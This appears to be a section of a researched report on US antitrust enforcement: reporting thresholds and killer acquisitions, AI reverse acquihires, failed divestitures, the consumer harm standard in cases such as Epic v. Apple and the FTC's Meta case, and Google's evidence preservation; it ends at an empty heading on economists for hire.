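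The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify both federal antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Congress exempted smaller deals because its members believed only very large mergers could do enough harm to merit review. An exempt merger can still be illegal, but officials have to discover it themselves.

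In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Other influences on mergers after 2001, such as a recession, should have affected both groups. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to the lighter scrutiny. The threshold change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the following ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

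The study shows that companies reacted to the threshold, but not that the extra mergers hurt anyone. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. Those industries are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Stapp also noted that the agencies blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 afterwards, out of more than 3,000, so the data could hardly reveal an effect on blocked mergers. Wollmann had acknowledged that the findings alone could not settle where the threshold should be.

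Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis addresses part of this objection because it measures local markets and patients' health. Patients need several treatments a week, so they use nearby clinics, and a local market may have two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million. One can buy the other and create a monopoly at a price far below any federal threshold. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and the companies had to report only about half of these changes.

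When companies had to report a purchase that would make a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale in nearly 90% of cases. When the purchase was exempt from reporting, the FTC almost never intervened, even against new monopolies. After the exempt purchases that raised concentration most, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Both rates had been stable before the purchases. The same structural presumption applied to all these deals, but it had little effect when officials did not know about them.

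Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis deal would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from lives saved, for $10 million in extra agency costs. The benefit figure comes from a model that predicts which deals companies would have abandoned, and the cost figure leaves out companies' filing costs. Dialysis is an unusual industry because Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. In hospital mergers, there is no evidence that prices rose more after unreported deals than after reported ones.

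### Buying a drug in order to shelve it

There is better evidence from drug development that some buyers deliberately keep deals below the threshold. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a drug, and a start-up is working on a substitute. If the substitute reached the market, the start-up would earn $40 million a year and the older company's profit would fall to $50 million. Their combined $90 million would be less than the older drug earns alone, so the older company can pay more for the project than it is worth to the start-up, and then shut it down. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) named this practice in *Killer Acquisitions*.

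"Killer Acquisitions" followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. It classed a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of disease by the same biological mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than projects bought by companies without an overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. The drop was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's own patent had years left, the cases in which a new rival would cost the buyer most.

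Cunningham and colleagues could not observe buyers' motives, so they estimated the number of killer acquisitions from the difference in development rates. In an average year, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed development activity, compared with 17.5% of other acquired projects. If a share *n* of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions with no chance of development, and the rest did as well as other acquired projects, then 13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%, so *n* is 23.4%. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3%, or about 46 a year. Using 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought, instead of 17.5% raises the estimate to 7.4%, or about 63 a year.

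These figures depend on overlapping projects being otherwise as promising as the rest. Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. If overlapping projects had already been failing, buyers might have paid less for them, but they did not. Only 22% of the target companies' inventors moved to the buyer, so few of these deals seem to have been a way of hiring scientists. The deals' effect on society is less clear than their effect on the projects, because the prospect of a lucrative sale may encourage people to start drug companies, a benefit Cunningham and colleagues did not try to measure.

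Their evidence on the reporting threshold comes from deals within 5% of it. Companies have to report a deal worth between the basic threshold and $200 million (adjusted each year) only if both the buyer and the target exceed certain levels of sales or assets. A young drug company usually has little of either, so in practice the threshold for drug deals was about $200 million. Overlapping deals clustered just below that threshold, and other deals did not. Buyers eventually launched 1.8% of the drugs they had bought just below it and 9.1% of those just above it.

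The percentages are consistent with one launch among 56 drugs below the threshold and six among 66 above it, so the comparison may rest on very few launches. But Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference around an invented threshold of $150 million, which suggests that the real threshold mattered.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes the same clustering across US mergers generally. These deals tended to offer lower premiums and to use payment terms that left more discretion over the stated value. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI developers to treat training-compute thresholds the same way.

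*Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found that deals too small to require reporting raised the net price of the drugs involved by an average of 60%, while larger deals had only a small and statistically insignificant effect.

Accounting rules widen the gap for companies whose value lies in research. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) point out in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that companies cannot record most of their intangible capital, such as know-how developed in-house, as assets. Because the reporting tests rely on book value, thousands of purchases of such companies have gone unreported. An AI start-up with a valuable model and little revenue would also look small on this measure.

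It is less certain that killer acquisitions are common among technology companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is often sceptical of antitrust intervention, notes that a later working paper by one of the three economists casts doubt on the idea in digital markets. Software buyers often want a start-up's engineers more than its product, and in AI some have hired the engineers without buying the company.

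### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In March 2024, the founders of the AI start-up Inflection and 70 of its employees left for Microsoft. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The $650 million total was more than five times the basic HSR threshold at the time, so an outright purchase at that price would normally have required a filing. Lawyers call the arrangement a reverse acquihire.

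Amazon hired the founders and about two-thirds of the staff of Adept, an AI start-up, in June 2024. Google made similar deals with Character AI and Windsurf. Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Scale AI's chief executive without a full takeover, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a licensing deal with Groq, which designs chips for inference, and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, gives $20 billion and calls the deal Nvidia's largest.

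The licence in Nvidia's deal with Groq was non-exclusive. Officials generally treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner keeps those rights and can in theory carry on as before. Employees are also free to change jobs. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, so the government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger although it was not one on paper. Groq still exists, but it may no longer be able to compete as it did.

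Officials in the United States were slow to respond. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine these deals to make sure they were not attempts to get around merger review. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal shortly after it was announced and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". The department could seek a fine, but reporting in September 2026 described an attempt to unwind the deal as unlikely.

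Ferguson blamed the workaround on the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable. People once explained the conglomerates in a similar way, and in both cases the timing supports only part of the explanation. The Inflection and Adept deals took place under Biden, but Nvidia announced the Groq deal eleven months into Donald Trump's second term. The agencies had kept the 2023 merger guidelines, so companies may still have expected strict treatment. A licence also closes faster than a merger under review, which appeals to companies under any administration.

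European authorities looked past the legal form of the Inflection deal but did not stop it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect taken over a business, since it had gained both the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's cartel office also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to have jurisdiction. The European Commission dropped its review after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

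Cloud companies can also gain influence over an AI developer by investing in it. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers. Some partnerships gave the investor consultation rights and a share of revenue, and committed the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. In the report, FTC staff did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

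### Selling stores to a buyer that fails

Companies that cannot avoid review may offer to sell enough of the overlapping business to make the concentration figures acceptable. In January 2015 the FTC allowed the supermarket chain Albertsons to buy its rival Safeway on condition that they sold 168 stores. Selling one of two neighbouring stores leaves the local HHI about where it was, but it protects customers only if the new owner competes as well as the old one did.

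Haggen, a chain of 18 stores in the Pacific Northwest, bought 146 of the stores Albertsons had been ordered to sell and grew ninefold within months. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2015. Albertsons bought back some of the stores, and in 2016 it bought most of what remained of Haggen. Haggen had accused Albertsons of sabotaging the transfer, which Albertsons denied, and the companies settled. Nobody proved that Albertsons chose a weak buyer on purpose, but a merging company has little reason to seek out a buyer that would compete well against it.

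Haggen's failure was extreme, but other divestitures failed too. In 2017 the FTC published a review of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. All the orders in which a company sold a complete, functioning business preserved competition. About 70% did so when the company sold only selected assets, as happened with Haggen, which received stores without the head office that used to run them.

Courts have since looked more closely at who would buy the assets that merging companies offer to sell. When Kroger tried to buy Albertsons, the companies offered to sell 579 stores to C&S, a grocery wholesaler with a small retail business. In December 2024 a federal judge in Oregon blocked the merger, partly because she doubted that C&S could run that many stores and compete successfully.

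### What agencies and lawmakers tried in response

The HSR rules have long had an anti-avoidance clause. If companies use a device to avoid notification, officials may disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The clause was in force throughout the period in which economists found deals clustering below the threshold, so it evidently did not prevent the clustering. It also requires evidence of purpose, and a company can usually offer another reason for a low price or a licence. The clause does not cover the purchase of a dialysis clinic genuinely worth $4 million, because the companies are not using a device to avoid notification. The Groq inquiry may show whether officials can use the clause against a licence combined with hiring.

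The 2023 merger guidelines allow the antitrust agencies to review a series of purchases together, which is meant to catch a company that buys many small rivals one by one. The FTC used the idea that year when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen medical practices in Texas. In 2024 a judge let the case against the company proceed but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had created it. Such a review can succeed only after the company has made several purchases, and by then some of the former rivals may be hard to re-establish.

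The evidence is strongest for requiring notice of more deals, although much of it comes from one industry. Federal law has moved in the opposite direction, because the threshold for notice rises each year with the size of the economy and is now about $134 million. Washington, California and Colorado now require notice of deals in all industries, and other states, including Oregon, New York and Illinois, have rules only for health care. Australia made notification compulsory in 2026, so it is too early to judge the result.

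The FTC has tried to get more information about the deals that companies already report. Under Biden it expanded the notification form, but a federal court in Texas struck the new rule down. Trump's FTC appealed, and in March 2026 it said it was considering another rule whatever the outcome of the appeal. More detailed forms would not reveal the small deals in Wollmann's studies, because the companies involved do not file at all.

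A merger-review threshold based on deal price covers purchases of expensive start-ups that have little revenue. Germany introduced one in 2017, set at €400 million. Microsoft paid more than that for the Inflection deal, but the law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection lacked.

Tennessee attorney general Skrmetti and his co-author Frazier have suggested a rebuttable presumption against acquisitions by dominant AI firms. Regulators could identify these firms by their purchases of computing power or their share of AI talent. This would avoid some disputes over market definition, but the presumption would not cover a deal that combined a licence with hiring unless the law also counted that as an acquisition.

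They also suggest approving some deals on condition that the buyer sell the acquired business if the market later becomes too concentrated, such as when a few firms hold most of the computing power. They offer these ideas for discussion without endorsing all of them. A later sale would require officials to separate businesses that had operated together for years. That difficulty led Congress to require advance notice of large mergers in 1976. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, based on the record of the large technology platforms, that keeping a market open to new competitors is far easier than reopening it later.

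## What evidence antitrust's consumer harm test demanded, and what it missed

From the late 1970s, US courts expected most antitrust plaintiffs to show that a practice had hurt consumers or probably would. The main exceptions were cases involving open collusion between rivals or mergers that fell under the weakened structural presumption.

### How consumer harm became the test

Robert Bork had been arguing for this change since 1966, when he claimed in a law journal that the Congress of 1890 cared only about consumer welfare. He also made the practical argument that a judge who must protect small shops, disperse political power and keep prices low has no way to rank these goals when they conflict, so the result depends on the judge's sympathies. With a single goal, he argued, lawyers can predict rulings and critics can show that a ruling was wrong.

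Bork defined consumer welfare as the total value the economy produces, including company profits. He would therefore have allowed a merger like the one in Oliver Williamson's example, even though customers end up paying more. Courts and agencies mostly adopted his phrase but not his definition. Under the agencies' guidelines, savings can justify a merger only if enough of them reach customers to prevent harm. The law professor Robert Lande also disputed Bork's account of what Congress intended, arguing in 1982 that it had mainly objected to monopolists taking money from buyers, a transfer that Bork's measure ignores.

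The Supreme Court moved towards the economic approach in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, which had 1% to 2% of national television sales in the early 1960s, cut the number of its retailers and let each one sell only from approved locations. Continental, a San Francisco dealer, moved sets to an unapproved shop in Sacramento, lost its franchise and sued. The Court had made such restrictions illegal per se ten years earlier, but it now reversed itself, reasoning that limits on competition among Sylvania's own dealers might help Sylvania compete with other brands. A dealer who pays for a showroom and trained staff wants some assurance that a nearby discounter will not take the sale. The Court held that any departure from the rule of reason must rest on "demonstrable economic effect".

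In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) the Court cited Bork and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription". Later courts quoted the phrase as a statement of antitrust's purpose, but the case decided only that a woman who had bought a hearing aid at an allegedly fixed price could sue for damages.

The Justice Department's 1982 merger guidelines turned the idea into a procedure. Their stated concern was market power, the ability of sellers to profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a significant period. Market shares still mattered, but as evidence about future prices. According to ITIF's *Antitrust Undone*, the approach has persisted across administrations, excludes social harms that involve no injury to competition, and sets no preferred number of firms for a market.

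### The steps of a rule-of-reason case

*Epic Games v. Apple* shows what the consumer harm test requires of a plaintiff. Apple let iPhone users install apps only from its own App Store and took a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases. Epic, which makes *Fortnite*, sued in 2020.

Epic first had to prove a substantial anticompetitive effect. A plaintiff can do this directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by showing that the defendant has market power and that the practice tends to harm competition. The trial judge found enough evidence for Epic to continue, partly because Apple's commission bore little relation to its costs.

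Apple then had to show a benefit. It argued that its control over apps improved security and privacy, and that this gave buyers a choice between iPhones and the more open Android phones. The judge accepted the argument, so Epic had to show that Apple could get the same benefit by less restrictive means. Epic pointed to Apple's Macs, whose users can install software from outside Apple's store after an automated malware scan. The judge was not persuaded that this system would protect phone users as well as human review does, or that Apple would still be paid for its technology.

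In the last step, the court weighs the harm against the benefit, which is awkward when the harm is a commission and the benefit is security. The trial judge had not done this explicitly. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that its precedents required the step, but it excused the omission and doubted that balancing added anything. Apple won on the federal antitrust claims but lost a California claim over its rule against developers telling users about other ways to pay.

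Few plaintiffs get as far as Epic did. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, studied 495 rule-of-reason decisions from 1977 to 1999. The plaintiff failed to show an anticompetitive effect in 84% of them, and the court balanced harm against benefit in only 4%. Carrier's update, covering the next decade, found that plaintiffs failed at this step in 97% of 222 cases and that courts balanced harm against benefit in five. In 2021 the Supreme Court cited a combined count of 809 such failures in 897 cases since 1977.

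These counts show that defendants seldom had to justify what they had done. Plaintiffs did most of the work and had to pay economists to analyse data that defendants often held. The counts do not show that the courts were too strict, because defendants tend to settle strong claims, which leaves weaker ones for judges to decide, and the prospect of triple damages encourages speculative suits.

### How a profit margin can decide the market

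A plaintiff who relies on market power must usually define a market. Economists often apply the hypothetical monopolist test using the critical loss, which is the share of sales a monopolist could lose before a price rise stopped being profitable.

Suppose the monopolist sells 1,000 units at $100 each, and each costs $55 to make. Its profit before fixed costs is $45,000. If it raises the price to $105, it earns $50 a unit and needs to sell only 900 units to make the same profit, so the critical loss is 10%. In general, if the price rises by *s* percent and the margin is *m* percent of the original price, the critical loss is *s*/(*s* + *m*), here 5/(5 + 45). If each unit instead costs $80 to make, the margin is 20% and the critical loss is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%.

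Suppose a survey indicates that a 5% price rise would drive away 15% of sales. With a 45% margin, the rise would lose money, so the market has to include the products those customers would buy instead, and the defendant's share shrinks. With a 20% margin, the rise would be profitable, and the market can stay narrow. The two sides could agree about how customers would behave and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether, say, sales staff salaries count as a per-unit cost when calculating the margin.

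On this reasoning high margins help defendants, but in 2003 two pairs of economists, Michael Katz with Carl Shapiro and Daniel O'Brien with Abraham Wickelgren, argued that it overlooks customer loyalty. A firm that chooses to keep a 45% margin must have fairly loyal customers, or it would cut its price to win more of them. In the standard model, such a firm would lose about 5/45, or 11%, of its sales if it alone raised its price by 5%. If a tenth of those lost customers switched to other products in the proposed market, which the hypothetical monopolist also owns, the monopolist's loss would fall to the critical 10%. With a 20% margin, a single firm would lose 25% of its sales, and a fifth of the lost customers would have to stay in the proposed market to bring the monopolist's loss down to the critical level, which would then be 20%.

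High margins therefore tend to support narrow markets. They also cast doubt on the survey, because a group of similar products should not lose 15% of its sales when one of them would lose only 11% by raising its price alone.

In 2000 a federal judge refused to block a merger of two hospital groups in Oakland and Berkeley, California. The judge found that the state had drawn the market too narrowly, relying partly on critical loss. Steven Tenn, then an economist at the FTC, later found that after the merger, prices at Summit, the Oakland hospital, rose more than at almost any comparable hospital in California.

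### Low prices and two-sided markets

*Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) raised the burden for plaintiffs who claim that a rival's prices are too low. Liggett, later renamed Brooke Group, had developed a market for cheap generic cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson entered it with deeper discounts. Liggett claimed that its rival sold below cost for 18 months to push generic prices up towards branded ones. A jury awarded Liggett almost $50 million in damages, before tripling, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

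The Court required proof that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a realistic prospect of recoupment (later charging enough to recover its losses). Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of cigarette sales, and the Court saw no plausible way for it to recoup them. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, buyers get lower prices and "consumer welfare is enhanced".

Suppose a firm loses $10 million a month for 18 months and then, once its rival has gone, earns an extra $5 million a month. Ignoring interest, it needs three years to recover the $180 million. If a new competitor would arrive after two years, the scheme loses money and the plaintiff's case fails. The plaintiff therefore has to forecast who would enter the market and when.

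Requiring plaintiffs to prove that a company could recoup its losses from low prices helps protect legitimate price cuts, but it works poorly against some predatory strategies. A predator may recover its losses in other cities where its reputation deters competitors or, as Lina Khan argued about Amazon, by charging more to sellers who depend on it. The EU's highest court does not require proof of recoupment. American plaintiffs have almost never won a predatory pricing case since 1993.

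*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) changed what counts as harm when a company serves two groups of customers. American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did and barred them from steering customers to cards that cost the shops less. The trial judge found that it had raised these fees 20 times in five years without losing many shops. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this evidence was not enough. It reasoned that a card network sells a single transaction to a shop and a cardholder at once, so the plaintiffs had to show harm across both groups taken together.

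If a shop pays a $3 fee on a $100 purchase and the cardholder gets $1 in rewards, the two together pay a net price of $2. If the fee rises to $3.50 and the reward to $1.50, the net price is still $2, so the higher fee alone does not prove consumer harm. Using the net price keeps a court from condemning a fee that mostly pays for rewards. It also leaves out people who pay in cash, even though shops recover their fees through higher prices for everyone.

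The ruling covers platforms that carry out a joint transaction between two sides, and the Court excluded newspapers. Even so, it has had odd results. In 2020 a federal judge in Delaware found that Sabre, which links airlines with travel agents, and Farelogix, which sold software to airlines, competed in the real world, but held that they did not compete under antitrust law because only Sabre was a two-sided platform. An appeals court vacated the decision after the companies abandoned their merger.

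### The case for requiring proof of harm

Rivals bring many antitrust suits, and a company loses sales whether its competitor cheats or offers something better. In an extreme example, *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), Brunswick had bought several failing bowling centres and kept them open. Nearby owners sued for the profits they would have made if those centres had closed, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused to award damages for an increase in competition. Their claim would have been harder to reject under a rule that considered only whether a large company had grown by acquisition.

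The harm test also restrains officials. An agency has to identify who is worse off and explain how the practice harmed them, and the defendant can challenge each claim. In a panel of competition lawyers published as *Antitrust* (Lim, Geradin and colleagues, 2021), Angela Zhang, who studies Chinese competition law, worried about a looser, open-ended standard in China, where courts seldom review antitrust agencies' decisions. She thought it would leave companies guessing how to comply and make abuse of power easier.

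ITIF goes further and treats the period since the late 1970s as a natural experiment, in which the United States asked for evidence of harm, Europe leaned towards preserving decentralised markets, and American technology companies came to lead the world. New American companies also displaced incumbents such as IBM and Xerox. The timing is suggestive, but the two economies differed in many other ways, including access to venture capital and the size of a home market with one main language. The United States also broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, a drastic change to the industry's structure, though the government won the breakup through a monopolisation suit.

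Another advantage is that forecasts of harm can be checked. If officials allow a merger because they expect prices to stay the same, economists can later see whether prices changed.

### What happened to prices after mergers

In 2014 Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg tested Bork's favourable view of mergers against 49 studies of completed mergers in markets with few sellers, 36 of which found that the merger had raised prices. They credited Bork with improving merger analysis but concluded that his merger policy was too permissive.

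John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, pooled the published studies to judge enforcement as a whole. In his 2013 review, prices rose after 38 of 46 closely studied mergers, and he put the average increase at about 7%. He expanded the work into a 2015 book, in which he argued that the agencies had become too lenient and that their remedies often failed.

Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, disputed Kwoka's findings. They argued that the studies he used covered a small, non-random sample of deals, drawn disproportionately from a few industries. They also argued that he gave imprecise estimates the same weight as precise ones and based his conclusions about remedies on very few cases. Kwoka defended his methods in a reply.

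Economists tend to study mergers that were close calls, so their results are a poor guide to what mergers do in general. Most mergers attract no study because nobody expects them to matter, and the average price rise was much smaller in the broader sample of packaged-goods mergers that Vivek Bhattacharya and colleagues examined. This selection matters less for judging whether officials drew the line in the right place, because close calls are the mergers near the line. Even then, an average price rise shows that officials allowed some harmful mergers, but not how many good ones a stricter rule would have stopped.

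Results from individual studies are more mixed. The Justice Department allowed Whirlpool to buy its rival Maytag in 2006. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg found that prices then rose for dishwashers and, more sharply, for clothes dryers, but not for refrigerators or washing machines. The merged company also offered fewer distinct models. Most studies of past mergers look only at prices, because shops record them, so they provide little evidence about the harms in the next cases.

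### Free services, privacy, innovation and wages

In principle, the consumer welfare standard covers all of these. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told the 2021 panel that the standard had never meant looking only at price and output, and that agencies and courts had acted on concerns about innovation many times. Charlotte Slaiman of the advocacy group Public Knowledge agreed that the standard is supposed to include innovation and quality, but thought courts had focused too much on price, perhaps because it is easier to model. She could not think of a case that had been only about innovation.

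Harm to innovation is hard to prove because the plaintiff has to describe a product that does not exist. The federal appeals court in Washington faced this problem in the 2001 Microsoft case. Microsoft had worked to keep the Netscape browser off personal computers, and nobody could know whether Netscape would otherwise have grown into a threat to Windows. The court held that the government did not have to prove it would have, as long as Microsoft's conduct appeared reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly. A stricter rule, it reasoned, would reward monopolists for eliminating rivals early. The relaxed standard applied only after the government had proved that Microsoft was a monopolist.

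Economists can treat privacy as part of a product's quality, and Slaiman argued that Facebook would protect its users' data better if it faced more competition. But privacy has no agreed unit of measurement, and people's behaviour is a poor guide to how much they value it if they do not know what a company does with their data.

Wages are easy to measure, but antitrust enforcers were late to consider them. A merger that lets employers pay less may even look like a cost saving that benefits consumers. In a 2021 study of hospital mergers, Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that four years after mergers that sharply increased concentration, nurses and pharmacy workers earned about 7% less than they otherwise would have. They found no clear effect on unskilled workers, who can more easily find jobs elsewhere.

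Courts have since used the doctrine to protect people who sell their work. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could offer athletes. The following year a federal judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying a rival publisher, Simon & Schuster, because authors of likely bestsellers would have received smaller advances. The Justice Department did not need to show that readers would pay more for books.

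### Facebook's purchase of Instagram

Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. The FTC reviewed the deal and let it proceed, as it did with Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. A structural presumption based on revenue would not have stopped the Instagram purchase either, because a company with no revenue has a market share of zero. Unlike the drug projects in the research on killer acquisitions, Instagram thrived under Facebook, so any harm to users came from losing the competition they might otherwise have had.

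In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta), alleging that it had maintained a monopoly by buying its rivals. The agency's complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Judge Boasberg ruled against the agency, and his reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows how hard it is to apply a price-based test to a free service.

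The FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised its price by making the apps worse, mainly with more advertising. Ads took up three times as much of Facebook's mobile feed in 2022 as in 2014. But when Meta showed some users no ads, they spent only 7% more time on Facebook. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions for a monthly fee, fewer than 0.01% of users pay for them. Judge Boasberg also found that the ads had become more relevant and that features such as Reels, Meta's short videos, had improved the apps.

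Time spent is an imperfect measure of how well an app serves people, since someone may dislike the ads but stay because their friends are there. The FTC tried to address this with Meta's own surveys, which showed users' opinion of the company falling for years. Boasberg concluded that the surveys mostly tracked news coverage. The largest fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He accepted that the scandal had exposed real privacy problems, but thought the surveys were too noisy to show that the product had become worse.

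He left open the possibility that the apps had improved and were still worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition. He called direct proof of this "elusive" and would consider this harm only after the FTC had proved a monopoly. The agency therefore had to rely on market shares.

The dispute over the market depended on where people go when they leave Meta's apps. Meta's expert, John List, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who used Facebook less moved the most time to YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent at least 58% more time on Instagram than they had on earlier weekends. Boasberg acknowledged that no evidence directly tested whether a monopolist would make the apps 5% worse, but he thought the pattern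 of switching was clear. Meta had about 30% of users' time in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. Excluding YouTube raised its share to 54%, which he still considered too little for a monopoly.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours stronger enforcement, has told the appeals court that Boasberg gave decisive weight to these experiments. But the FTC offered no measurements of substitution of its own, and its preferred market left out TikTok, the app Meta had spent billions of dollars to imitate.

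Timing also worked against the FTC. The statute that lets it seek an injunction applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and Boasberg read this to require a monopoly at the time of judgment. He wrote that apps for keeping up with friends may have formed a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. The agency would therefore lose even if Meta had been a monopolist for years after buying Instagram but no longer was one. The FTC Act creates this obstacle, not the consumer welfare standard, but a test that takes five years to apply makes it more serious. Boasberg noted that his own opinions in 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok.

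In its appeal of the Meta monopoly case, the FTC argues that no other court has demanded proof of a violation at the time of the decision (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). The District of Columbia and 28 states support the FTC, arguing that judging companies as of the date of the complaint deters misconduct (MLex, *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce has urged the court not to revive the case. The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

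Winning on timing would not be enough for the FTC. An agency spokesperson described Meta's market power in 2020 as "on full display", according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). But TikTok already had 93 million monthly US users that September, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court that those users did not count when measuring Meta's market power.

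## How firms shaped the evidence of harm

Judge Boasberg relied heavily on Meta's own data and experiments when he ruled for the company. This is normal under a harm test, because the accused company usually holds the records that would show whether it hurt anyone. It can therefore influence the evidence before and during a case. A judge has found that Google did so improperly, by failing to preserve evidence. Other ways of influencing the evidence are mostly lawful, and it is often hard to tell whether they misled anyone.

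### Deleted chats and words to avoid

For years, Google's internal chat service deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee clicked a button to keep them, according to The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant messages. Google preserved emails but let employees decide which chats were relevant. It changed the policy in 2023, more than two years after the Justice Department sued it over search and Epic sued it over the Android app store.

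Judge James Donato, who heard the Epic case in San Francisco, ruled in 2023 that Google had "willfully" failed to keep relevant chats. He ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of proving this, and later told jurors that they could, but did not have to, assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. They found for Epic that December, and nobody knows how much the instruction contributed.

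Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the government's search case against Google in 2024, described a broader effort by the company to avoid leaving a record. Google had taught employees not to write terms such as "market share" and "dominance". Under an initiative called "communicate with care", employees added lawyers to messages and marked them as privileged, though that label properly covers only requests for legal advice and the replies. Edelman reports in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that chief executive Sundar Pichai admitted marking emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential.

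Mehta did not sanction Google, because the missing chats would not have changed his decision that it had broken the law. Judge Leonie Brinkema also did not sanction Google in the government's 2025 case over advertising technology, although she wrote that its conduct "may well be sanctionable". Google has denied mishandling evidence.

Google lost all three cases despite the deletions, and the two judges who sat without a jury saw no need for a penalty because the surviving evidence was enough. When the surviving evidence is too weak, the government may never sue, and then no judge is likely to learn what a company deleted.

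The chats are the clearest example of manipulation, since Donato found that the failure to preserve them was intentional. Large companies routinely train employees to choose their words carefully, and this has a legitimate purpose, because an employee's boast about crushing a competitor can also mislead a court.

Under a rule based on market share, the chats would have mattered less as evidence. Mehta found that Google handled about 89% of general searches in the United States, a figure that did not depend on the chats. He still had to decide whether general search engines were a separate market from specialised sites such as Amazon and Expedia. Judges often decide such questions by looking at how a company's own staff describe its competitors, so a structural rule would give companies just as much reason to control their employees' vocabulary.

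### Economists for hire

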